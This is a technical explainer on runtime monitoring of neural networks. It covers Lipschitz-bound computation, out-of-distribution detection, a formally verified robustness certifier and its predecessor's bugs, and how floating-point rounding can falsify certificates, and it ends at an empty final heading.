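# Runtime monitoring of neural networks: checking Lipschitz bounds and detecting out-of-distribution inputs

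## Lipschitz bounds, out-of-distribution inputs and runtime monitors

Runtime monitoring of a neural network means running a second, usually simpler component beside the network after release. The monitor checks the network's inputs or outputs, and it raises an alarm or switches to a safe alternative when a check fails. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that training fits to examples. Engineers can test it on only a finite set of cases, and in use it receives inputs that nobody tested. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that the network gives wrong answers with high confidence on some of these inputs, so its confidence scores cannot serve directly as a warning.

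Some monitors rely on a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. Others test whether an input resembles the training data. A Lipschitz bound can be proved, while users have to judge a test of resemblance by its error rates because it is statistical.

### The Lipschitz constant

Lipschitz continuity bears the name of the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. A function f has the property if some number L satisfies

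‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, here the ordinary Euclidean length. The smallest L that works is the exact Lipschitz constant, and any larger number is an upper bound. For f(x) = 3x the exact constant is 3, while 5 is a correct but looser bound. If f is differentiable, the constant equals the greatest steepness of f anywhere. In several dimensions, steepness means the norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives.

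The inequality above is global, since it covers every pair of inputs. Some functions, such as x², have no finite global constant because their slope grows without limit. Between 0 and 1, however, the slope of x² never exceeds 2, so its local constant there is 2. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) defines a network's local constant as the smallest L that satisfies the inequality for all pairs of inputs in a stated region, which it takes to be a ball around one input. Unlike the global constant, the local one depends on the input and the radius as well as the function, as *The robust way to stack and bag* (Tholeti and Kalyani, 2022) notes. A local constant never exceeds the global one and is often much smaller, but it gives no guarantee outside its region.

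### Bounding the constant from the weights

A ReLU network alternates between linear layers, which multiply their input by a weight matrix W and add a fixed vector b, and the ReLU function, which replaces every negative entry with zero. A linear layer's outputs for two inputs u and v differ by W(u − v), because b cancels. The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, so it is the layer's Lipschitz constant. ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, because replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart.

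It remains to chain the layers. If g has constant L(g) and h has constant L(h), then applying the definition twice gives

‖h(g(x)) − h(g(y))‖ ≤ L(h) · ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ L(h) · L(g) · ‖x − y‖.

For a network with K linear layers the result is the bound that Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) state in their review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*:

L(f) ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ · … · ‖W_K‖₂.

This is cheap, at one spectral norm per layer, though a guarantee also requires that the computation never put a norm too low.

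The product can lie far above the true constant, and a network with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show it. Let W₁ have the rows (10, 0) and (0, 1), let W₂ have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 10), and leave out the added vectors. Each matrix has spectral norm 10, so the product bound is 100. Multiplying out gives

f(x₁, x₂) = (10 · max(0, x₁), 10 · max(0, x₂)).

ReLU never increases a distance, so the output moves at most 10 times as far as the input. A step from (1, 1) to (2, 1) moves the output exactly 10 times as far, so the exact Lipschitz constant is 10. The product is ten times too high because it counts the largest stretch of both W₁ and W₂. W₁ stretches most along the first axis and W₂ along the second, so no difference between inputs receives both stretches.

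ReLU can also create a gap between the product of the spectral norms and the true Lipschitz constant. Take one input x, and let W₁ be the column (1, −1) and W₂ the row (1, −1). Then f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x, which has Lipschitz constant 1. Both matrices have spectral norm √2, so the product is 2. The gap arises because the two hidden units are never active at once, even though the matrices' directions of greatest stretch align.

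In deep networks these losses multiply. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, studied an idealised case in which each matrix has one dominant direction of stretch and these directions are random. Each ReLU layer then inflates the product bound by a factor of about π, or roughly 100 in total for five linear layers. They also trained small networks, with 20 neurons per layer, on 15,000 synthetic points. The inputs were two-dimensional, so a grid search over them comes close to the true Lipschitz constant. The table compares this estimate with the product bound and with SeqLip, their tighter bound, which treats consecutive layers in pairs.

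| Layers | Product of spectral norms | SeqLip bound | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

As depth increases from 4 to 10 layers, the grid-search value grows about 2.6-fold, while the product grows nearly 600-fold. Khromov and Singh (2023) found in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* that for ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, the product bound is about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the greatest steepness at any sampled image. They argue that the true value over realistic images is close to the lower figure, which is plausible, but sampling cannot prove it.

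Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. Unless P = NP, which few experts expect, no algorithm can do it for every network in time polynomial in the network's size. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating the constant is NP-hard for networks with three or more layers. They also show that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, the best possible method is essentially brute force, which enumerates all the regions on which the network is linear.

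These worst-case results do not rule out useful algorithms. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) gives an exact method for computing local constants under two other norms. The method can take exponential time, but stopping it early still gives a valid upper bound. The time needed to compute Xu and Sivaranjani's local bounds grows only linearly with network depth. In their experiments, the bounds approached the norm of the Jacobian at the centre of the region as the region shrank.

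### What it means to check a bound at deployment

While a network's weights are fixed, its global Lipschitz constant is the same for every input. Checking the bound at deployment therefore means recomputing it after the weights change, using it to test a single output, or comparing observed data with it.

Recomputing the Lipschitz bound makes sense when a system keeps learning after deployment, or when engineers retrain it or compress its weights. Each update changes the function the network computes, so the old bound may not hold.

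A classifier computes a score for each class and chooses the class with the highest score. Testing whether one output is robust requires the margin, which is the gap between the chosen class's score and a competing one. If L is a Lipschitz bound on the whole vector of scores, the gap between any two scores changes by at most √2 · L times the change in the input. If the margin over every other class is above √2 · L · ε, every input within distance ε receives the same class, and the output is certified robust at that distance.

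The two-output network above can serve as a small classifier. At the input (1, 0.5) its scores are 10 and 5, a margin of 5. For ε = 0.1, the exact constant of 10 requires a margin of 1.41, so the output passes. The product bound of 100 requires a margin of 14.1, so the same output fails, even though no input within 0.1 of this one would change the class. A loose bound therefore makes a monitor reject good outputs, but it does not make the monitor accept bad ones.

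Measurements can refute an assumed Lipschitz bound. Suppose engineers assume that a vehicle's stopping distance changes by at most 4 metres for each metre per second of speed. In two test stops, the vehicle takes 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second and 56 metres from 21. The distance changes by 6 metres, so the assumption is false. Even if each distance measurement is off by up to half a metre, the true change is at least 5 metres, which still exceeds the bound.

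No finite set of such pairs can confirm the bound, because the curve might rise steeply and come back down between any two tested speeds without changing the data. Khromov and Singh give an example with a small classifier on a two-dimensional input. The greatest steepness at any training point was 135.8, but when they sampled a million points across the whole input region, they found a steepness of 144.2. A claimed bound of 140 would have passed a check at every training point and still been false. Even 144.2 is only a lower bound on the true constant.

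When a network's weights are known and an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant has been computed correctly, there is no need to check pairs of outputs against the bound, since a violation would point to a fault in the software or the arithmetic. Comparing pairs is useful when the weights are unavailable. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) treats the deployed model as a black box. Its monitor observes one long sequence of inputs and outputs and raises an alarm when two similar inputs have led to dissimilar outputs.

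### The network's constant and the constant of the real process

Many networks approximate a real-world process, such as a vehicle braking to a stop, as in the example, or power flowing through an electrical grid. The process may have its own Lipschitz constant, which is easy to confuse with the network's. Engineers can bound the network's constant from its weights, but because the process has no weights, they can only assume its constant, perhaps from physics, or estimate it from measurements. The largest rate of change between points in a finite set of exact measurements never exceeds the true constant and may be well below it.

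A network's Lipschitz constant is enough to show that nearby inputs receive nearby outputs, but not that those outputs are correct. For example, a network that outputs 0 for every input has a Lipschitz constant of 0, the best possible, yet its outputs may be wrong by any amount. Showing that outputs stay near the true values away from the measured points also requires knowing how fast the true values can change there, which rests on an assumption that no one can verify by inspecting the network.

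### Out-of-distribution inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Researchers do not agree on how to apply this definition. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the degree to which an image is out of distribution as inherently hard to define.

Part of the difficulty is choosing what to compare inputs against. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish the model's training data from the operational design domain, the range of conditions for which engineers designed the whole system. They give the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car developed for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the design domain. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images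 lies inside the design domain but outside what the model has adequately learned. Both signs count as OOD, but they call for different remedies. More training data could fix the problem with the rare European sign, while the Chinese sign may mean that the car is somewhere it should not drive itself.

Researchers also distinguish covariate shift from semantic shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and correct label stays the same, as when a vision model trained on daytime images runs at night. A software fault can cause one too, and Hodge and colleagues mention a module that reads a temperature as Celsius when the system works in Fahrenheit. In a semantic shift, as most authors use the term, the inputs include classes that were not in the training data.

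*COOkeD* (2025) counts only new classes as OOD. It treats a covariate-shifted input as in-distribution because, it argues, the classifier should handle it. By that definition, a night-time photograph of a familiar sign should not raise an alarm, but Hodge and colleagues would want to detect it. Ferreira and colleagues use "semantic shift" differently, to mean a known class with unusual attributes, such as an overturned truck. A detection rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which inputs were labelled as OOD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) disputes whether the usual methods address the right question.

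### Monitors, soundness and error rates

Ferreira and colleagues describe safety monitors as components that check for violations of specific safety properties and trigger corrective actions. They say a monitor should be simple because it has to be more reliable than the system it monitors. The corrective action is often a fallback, such as switching to a simpler controller, braking the vehicle, or handing the decision to a person. Every fallback interrupts the task, so a good monitor has to make the system safer without making it too much less useful. The metrics in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) account for this trade-off.

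A check is sound if it never reports that a property holds when it does not. The margin test is sound for any correct upper bound on L, including the loose bound of 100 that rejected a safe output. A sound check can still be useless, because soundness does not prevent it from rejecting every output.

OOD detectors generally lack this property. A detector scores each input, usually from the network's internal values or outputs, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Its true positive rate is the share of OOD inputs that trigger an alarm, and its false positive rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that do. Suppose four OOD inputs score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five in-distribution inputs score 0.7, 0.5, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1.

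| Alarm above | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.55 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

Lowering the threshold detects more OOD inputs but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for all thresholds, and the area under it, the AUROC, summarizes the detector's performance in one number. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs. The four OOD inputs score higher in 5, 5, 4 and 3 of them, 17 in all, so the AUROC is 17/20 = 0.85. Random guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

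AUROC does not account for how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose one input in a thousand is OOD and the threshold is 0.55. Among 10,000 inputs, the detector then catches 7 or 8 of the 10 OOD inputs and raises about 2,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 270 is real. An operator would probably switch such a monitor off, despite its respectable AUROC of 0.85.

### One run or all runs

Verification before release tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated set. For neural networks, this takes a lot of computation. Froese and colleagues note that even deciding whether a ReLU network gives a positive output for at least one input is NP-hard. A monitor has a far easier task because it examines only the inputs that occur. It also runs on the real system, with its worn sensors and software faults, whereas a proof applies to a mathematical model of that system.

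A runtime monitor checks only the inputs the system receives, so a year without alarms proves nothing about the next input. An alarm also comes only after the trouble has begun, so the system needs enough time to reach its fallback. Hodge and colleagues therefore place monitoring inside a safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. Evidence from development supports claims about the design domain, and the monitor checks during operation that the assumptions behind those claims still hold.

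The margin test combines the two approaches. Engineers establish the bound L for all inputs once before release, and the monitor then makes one comparison per output.

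## A verified program that checks each output against a Lipschitz bound

A mistake in the few lines of code that run the margin test, or in the code that computes the Lipschitz bound, can make a program certify outputs that are not robust. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) wrote both parts in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove that code meets its specification. Earlier certification methods often came with proofs on paper, which cover the mathematics but not the program that implements it.

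The program computes the Lipschitz bounds once per network and stores them. The check on each output uses only the scores, the stored bounds and the chosen distance ε, so it can run as a monitor without reading the input or the weights.

### The test for one output

The margin test in the previous section used one Lipschitz bound for the whole vector of scores. Tobler and colleagues give each pair of classes i and j its own margin Lipschitz bound L_ij, which limits how fast the margin m(x) = f_j(x) − f_i(x) between their scores can change:

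|m(x) − m(y)| ≤ L_ij · ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y.

If the network chooses class j at x, the margin of j over a competing class i is at least m(x) − L_ij · ε at any input within distance ε. The output passes if m(x) > L_ij · ε for every competing class i.

If an output has a margin of 3, the bound is 4 and the radius is 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. That leaves at least 1.8, so the output passes. With the same bound and radius, a margin of 1 could fall to −0.2, so that output fails.

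Dividing the margin by the bound gives the radius up to which an output passes, here 0.75 and 0.25. With several classes, each class other than the top one gives its own radius, and the output passes only up to the smallest. That radius may not come from the class with the second-highest score. For example, a class 3 points below the top score with a bound of 4 gives a radius of 0.75, while a class 4 points below with a bound of 8 gives only 0.5.

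The bounds L_ij come from the layers' spectral norms, with a refinement at the last layer. That layer computes the score of class j as the product of a row of weights w_j with the vector h from the layer before. The margin is therefore (w_j − w_i) · h, which changes by at most ‖w_j − w_i‖ times the change in h. Multiplying by the spectral norms of the earlier layers gives

L_ij = ‖w_j − w_i‖ · ‖W_{K−1}‖₂ · … · ‖W₁‖₂.

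This refined bound is never looser than the general bound on the gap between two scores, √2 times the product of all the norms. For the two-output network of the previous section, the general bound is 141 and the refined bound is 100.5.

### Networks trained to pass

For an ordinary deep network, the product of spectral norms is so large that almost no output would pass the test. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) made the test practical by training networks to pass it. Tobler and colleagues took their certifier's design from this work.

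Leino and colleagues add one more output to the network, meaning "not robust here". In the version that uses margin bounds, its score is the largest value of f_i(x) + L_ij · ε over the competing classes i. The network abstains if this exceeds the score of the chosen class j, which makes the comparison a margin test. "Not robust here" is never the right answer during training, so the usual penalty for wrong answers also applies to every training example that fails the test. This pushes margins up and the Lipschitz bound down. The resulting network is globally robust, meaning that if two inputs lie within a set distance of each other, it gives them the same class or abstains on at least one of them.

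For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Leino and colleagues computed an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of more than ten million for a network with standard training and 15.8 for a globally robust one. A search for steep places in the robust network found a slope of 11.0, so its bound is at most about 1.4 times the true constant.

A local bound would be tighter still, but the monitor would have to compute a new one for every input. Leino and colleagues proved that, for any finite set of inputs that a classifier can certify with local bounds, some other classifier gives them the same classes and certifies all of them with a global bound. The theorem does not show that training will find that classifier. Using a global bound, their method certified the CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds, while randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each input,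 took over ten hours.

### Bounding a spectral norm from above

The proof of the margin test needs upper bounds on the spectral norms. If a program computes a norm that is too low, L_ij may be too low as well, and the test may certify outputs it should reject. Leino and colleagues used power iteration, the standard method, which can underestimate the norms.

Power iteration starts from a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, where M is the weight matrix and Mᵀ its transpose. Each step turns v further towards the direction that M stretches most. The estimate is ‖Mv‖ / ‖v‖, the factor by which M stretches v. The spectral norm is the largest such factor for any vector, so the estimate approaches it from below and never exceeds it. If the starting vector is perpendicular to the direction of greatest stretch, the estimate may never converge to the norm.

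Tobler and colleagues instead used Gram iteration, which Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, had introduced as an alternative. It works on the matrix and needs no starting vector. Two facts make it an upper bound:

- The spectral norm of MᵀM is the square of the spectral norm of M.
- The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is never below the spectral norm.

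The method replaces M with MᵀM n times, takes the Frobenius norm of the result, and then takes the square root n times to undo the squaring. Stopping early gives a looser bound that is still valid.

A matrix that stretches one axis by 3 and the other by 2 shows the difference. Its spectral norm is 3.

| Steps | Power iteration from (1, 1) | Power iteration from (0, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
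| 0 | 2.550 | 2 | 3.606 |
| 1 | 2.859 | 2 | 3.138 |
| 2 | 2.969 | 2 | 3.014 |
| 3 | 2.994 | 2 | 3.0003 |

Gram iteration converges quickly because the repeated roots shrink the error. The Frobenius norm of a matrix with 512 rows is at most √512, or about 22.6, times its spectral norm. After 12 steps the program takes the 4,096th root of that factor, so the result exceeds the spectral norm by less than 0.1%. In a comparison by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration converged to within numerical precision in fewer than 12 steps, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000.

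Repeated squaring quickly produces very large numbers, so the Dafny program divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm at each step and truncates the entries to 16 decimal places. It records the scaling factor and an upper bound on the truncation error, and accounts for both in the final bound. It also uses exact fractions and rounds square roots upward, so its arithmetic cannot make the bound too low.

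The proof relies on three assumptions that Tobler and colleagues gave Dafny: the two facts about matrix norms and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about vectors. All three are textbook mathematics, so assuming them casts little doubt on the result. The specification also assumes that the network calculates with exact real numbers, whereas a deployed network rounds. The program accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without biases (the added vectors b).

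### Flaws in the earlier program

Tobler and colleagues examined the program that Leino and colleagues had published and found three ways to make it certify outputs that were not robust.

One was a bug in power iteration. To rescale the vector to length 1 after each step, the program divided it by its length plus 0.000000001, a number added to avoid dividing by zero. This makes no practical difference for ordinary weights, but if the weights are so small that the vector's length falls below the added number, each rescaling makes the vector too short and the estimated norm too low. For a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, the program computed a norm about 6% below the true value.

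To exploit the bug, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary network, with no robust training, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. Scaling a ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor, so these changes preserved the network's scores and true Lipschitz constant, but the program's estimate of that constant fell sharply. The program reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust at a distance of 1.58. The best network that Leino and colleagues had trained for that distance reached about 63%. Tobler and colleagues then attacked the certified images and, for 8,682 of them, found a nearby input that the network classified differently.

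Another bug was that, when computing the score for "not robust here", the program left out every class tied for the highest score instead of only the chosen class. If all scores were equal, no competing class remained, and the program certified the output at any distance, although a tie is the least robust output possible. Someone who knows the weights can search for an input that makes all scores zero, and Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for all three networks they tested.

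The remaining flaw came from the program's limited arithmetic precision. For extremely small weights, the program computed Lipschitz bounds of exactly zero and then certified every output.

These failures required deliberately altered weights or specially chosen inputs, so testing on ordinary networks would not have revealed them. On the globally robust networks described below, the old program's figures were nearly the same as the verified program's, so there is no sign that the bugs distorted the ordinary results. The bugs matter to anyone who downloads a network from a stranger and relies on the program to confirm that it is robust.

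### Results on three image sets

Tobler and colleagues trained globally robust networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, which contains small grey images of clothing. Each test set has 10,000 images. Verified robust accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the program also certifies.

| | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance ε | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.141 |
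| Accuracy | 98.4% | 89.1% | 57.7% |
| Certified robust | 95.74% | 83.65% | 46.12% |
| Verified robust accuracy | 95.40% | 79.54% | 35.95% |
| Time to compute the bounds | 17 minutes | about 20 minutes | 19 hours |

The distances are small. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an MNIST change of size 0.3 could alter one pixel by 0.3 or all 784 pixels by about 0.01 each. Rotating a digit or shifting it sideways exceeds this distance because it changes many pixels by a lot.

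Replacing power iteration with a sound method lowered the certified shares by only 0.02 to 0.30 percentage points compared with the unverified program. On MNIST, attacks succeeded on about 2.5% of the images, so no sound method could have certified more than about 97.5%. The verified program came within 1.72 points of that limit.

The results are much less favourable on CIFAR-10, where a monitor built on this network would raise an alarm on more than half of ordinary test images, partly because the network is fragile. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, attacked the same network and found that at least 33.4% of the test images are not robust. Another 20.5% were neither certified as robust nor successfully attacked, which Murray takes as a sign that the global bound is loose. Tobler and colleagues also suggest that fully connected ReLU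 networks may be too limited for the task, since other designs had reached a verified robust accuracy of 78.1%, though without a verified program.

Checking one output took about 8 milliseconds, including reading the scores as text and printing the result. The check takes one multiplication and a few comparisons per class, regardless of the network's size.

### When the weights change

Dafny proved that an output that passes the check is robust if the stored numbers are valid Lipschitz bounds for the network that produced the scores. The check cannot test that condition because it never reads the weights. If the weights change but the stored bounds are not updated, the program keeps certifying outputs, but the proof no longer covers them.

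Planned retraining is the simplest case, since engineers can compute new bounds before they release the new network. Computing them with the Dafny program delays an update by 17 minutes to 19 hours. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory and time, also changes the weights, so it requires new bounds.

Most of this delay is now avoidable. Murray ran Gram iteration in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, tracked the rounding error and added it to the result, so it remains an upper bound. On a newer laptop, computing the norms took 5.5 seconds for the MNIST network, 10.3 for Fashion MNIST and 19.5 for CIFAR-10. The norms agreed with the exact ones to about ten digits. Murray proved the method correct in Rocq, a proof assistant, but the program itself is Python and, unlike the slower program, is unverified.

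A fault in a memory chip can flip a single bit of a stored weight without anyone noticing, and faster computation does not help with that. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The scores could then become so large that their margins easily clear the old bounds, making outputs more likely to pass the check. A monitor needs a separate safeguard against this, such as regularly comparing a checksum of the weights with the one recorded when the bounds were computed.

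Timing is hardest for networks that learn in operation. If the weights change every second, a calculation that takes even 20 seconds always describes an old network. The system can instead correct the old bound after each update. If an update adds a matrix D to the weights W, the new spectral norm is at most ‖W‖₂ plus the Frobenius norm of D, and computing the Frobenius norm takes a single pass over D's entries. For example, a norm of 3 and an update with Frobenius norm 0.01 give a new bound of 3.01. But these corrections never lower the bound, so after 1,000 such updates it would be 13, even if the true norm had stayed near 3. The system therefore still needs a full recomputation from time to time.

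Updating only the last layer makes the problem much easier. *Control-Theoretic Techniques for Online Adaptation of Deep Neural Networks in Dynamical Systems* (Elkins and Fahimi, 2024) adapts a network this way while it predicts the motion of a simulated oscillator whose behaviour differs from the training data. In a classifier updated this way, the spectral norms of the earlier layers would stay valid. The monitor would only have to recompute the lengths ‖w_j − w_i‖ (45 for ten classes), and could do so after every update.

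Another approach is to force the weights to respect a bound chosen in advance. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) introduced the basic step, which divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. Every layer then has norm 1, and so does their product. To hold a network of K layers to a bound γ, the same step gives each layer a norm of γ^(1/K):

W ← γ^(1/K) · W / ‖W‖₂.

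Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, describe this rescaling as a representative way to limit a learned model's Lipschitz constant during training. Elkins and Fahimi also apply it only in training, where it limits how much noisy inputs can disturb the later adaptation. An adaptive network could repeat the rescaling after every update in operation. *Random Matrix Theory Proves that Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data Behave as Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) offers some support for this with a simulation that changed a weight matrix at random and applied a milder form of the rescaling after each change. The matrix's largest stretch stayed within the limit proved in the paper.

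The rescaling needs an upper bound on the norm, for the same reason as the margin test. Suppose the limit for a layer is 2 and an update raises its norm to 2.5. Multiplying the weights by 2/2.5 brings the norm back to 2. If power iteration has only reached an estimate of 2.2, the program multiplies by 2/2.2 and leaves a norm of about 2.27, above the limit.

Rescaling keeps the stored bound true, but it does not make a classifier more robust. In a ReLU network without biases, halving a layer's weights halves the scores, the margins and the bound, so the ratio of margin to bound, which sets the certified radius, stays the same. Rescaling matters more for a network that controls a machine, because the size of its output has a direct physical effect.

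### A certified output can be wrong or meaningless

The margin test, like the Lipschitz bound it relies on, cannot show that an output is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a certificate gives a distance to the nearest change of class, whether or not the predicted class is right.

The difference between the share of images certified and the verified robust accuracy is the share that were certified but misclassified. On CIFAR-10, the Dafny program certified 4,612 of the 10,000 test images, and the network had misclassified 1,017 of those, or 22%. About 5% of the certified images were misclassified on Fashion MNIST, and about 0.4% on MNIST. None of these images had been altered. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) describes how an attacker can alter images so that a certified classifier mislabels them and still issues a certificate with a large radius.

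A pass does not show that an input resembles the training data, either. The networks Tobler and colleagues certified are ReLU networks without biases, so multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies every score by the same number. The margins between scores grow as the input is scaled up, but the threshold L_ij · ε does not change. Any input on which one class leads will therefore pass if it is scaled up enough.

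The small two-output network illustrates this. With its margin bound of 100.5 and ε = 0.1, an output needs a margin above 10.05 to pass. The input (1, 0.5) has a margin of 5 and fails, while (1000, 500) has a margin of 5,000 and passes, even if all the training data lay between 0 and 1. The certificate is true, since every input within 0.1 of (1000, 500) gets the same class, but it does not establish that the class is meaningful there.

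Biases do not prevent this, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) show in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and is linear, apart from a constant, in each. An input moved outward from the origin in a straight line eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from there each score changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes share exactly the same rates in that region, which hardly ever happens in a trained network, one class's lead over all the others grows without limit in almost every direction. The network's confidence in that class, which is the probability usually computed from the scores, approaches 100%. Neither a confidence threshold nor the margin test can catch such inputs.

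The theorem requires inputs that can be scaled up far enough, but pixel values have a fixed range, so it does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. A sensor that reports speed or pressure in the wrong units, however, can easily produce a value a thousand times too large. Scaling also affects the test within the range of valid images. For a network without biases, halving the brightness of a digit halves its margins, so a dim but familiar digit can fail while a bright, meaningless pattern passes.

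Leino and colleagues hoped that their networks would abstain only on inputs unlike the data. Their training discourages abstaining on familiar examples, but nothing in it encourages abstaining on unfamiliar ones. The score for "not robust here" is only L_ij · ε higher than a competing class's score, and the chosen class's score can exceed it far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a differently designed extra class and proves that this class comes to dominate as an input moves far from the training data.

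## When rounding errors make a certificate false

The verified certifier calculates with exact fractions, but its proof also treats the network's arithmetic as exact. Deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits and rounds each result to fit. The usual format, float32, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Murray, who co-wrote the certifier, showed that this rounding can make its certificates false and worked out a margin test that allows for rounding.

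Rounding inside the certifier is a separate problem. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, showed that this rounding can overstate the distance within which an output is robust, and they proposed using interval arithmetic that rounds outward. Exact fractions also solve this problem, but a more precise certifier doesn't change how the network itself rounds. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a method can correctly bound a network computed in exact arithmetic and still fail to bound the deployed one.

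Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already found false robustness claims from a complete verifier. Such a verifier can prove every robust output robust, so it has no slack to absorb rounding errors. The margin test has slack because a global Lipschitz bound usually overstates how sensitive the network is near a given input. Until Murray's work, nobody knew whether that slack was enough to prevent false certificates.

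### Why a rounded network is not a Lipschitz function

The function f(x) = 1 + x has Lipschitz constant 1. In float32, the next number above 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³, about 1.00000012, so for small positive x the computer rounds the sum to one of these two values. At x = 2⁻²⁴ it returns 1. At the next float32 number, which is larger by 2⁻⁴⁷, it returns 1 + 2⁻²³. The change in the output is about 17 million times the change in the input.

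The graph of the rounded function is a staircase. If the inputs can be any real numbers, two inputs on either side of a step's edge can be arbitrarily close while their outputs differ by a full step, so no L satisfies the Lipschitz inequality. Float32 contains only finitely many numbers, so some L does satisfy it, but even the smallest such L is far too large to be useful.

The result also depends on the machine's numerical precision and the order in which it performs operations. Szász and colleagues give the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes to 0 in float32 and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic (float64). Reordering the sum as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 even in float32. Two machines with the same weights can therefore compute different scores.

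Rounding errors matter for the margin test when the margin is tiny. With a margin of 0.000001, a Lipschitz bound of 4 and a radius of 0.0000001, the margin can fall by at most 0.0000004 in exact arithmetic, so the output passes the test. If rounding can shift the margin by 0.000002, the deployed network may still choose another class within that radius.

### Three searches for false certificates

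Murray first searched for any false certificate on the three networks that Tobler and colleagues had certified. The search started from a test image, used a standard attack to find a nearby point with a different class, and closed in on the boundary between the two. The goal was to find an input that the verified program certified at some radius, and a second input within that radius that the float32 network classified differently. The search then moved the certified input as far from the boundary as it could while keeping the certificate false.

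The search found false certificates for all three networks, at radii of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. Murray confirmed every distance and every margin test in exact arithmetic. These radii are too small to matter for ordinary images. An image file usually stores each pixel value as one of 256 levels, so the smallest change is 1/255, or about 0.004, some 2,000 times the largest radius. For networks that run in 16-bit arithmetic, however, the search found false certificates at radii large enough to matter for the task.

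Murray then searched for counterexamples to the certificates that a user would rely on. The search started from each certified test image, used the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, and accepted only counterexamples that an ordinary image file could store. It found none on the three networks as trained, but it can miss counterexamples, so this does not prove that none exist.

The last search assumed that someone else controls the network's parameters. Murray altered them in a way that leaves the Lipschitz bounds unchanged but makes the rounding errors much larger. The same attack then refuted the certificates of 24 test images on MNIST, 204 on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, all at the standard radii. So a certifier whose proof assumes exact arithmetic does not protect someone who downloads a network from a stranger, even if the proof is machine-checked.

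### A margin test that allows for rounding

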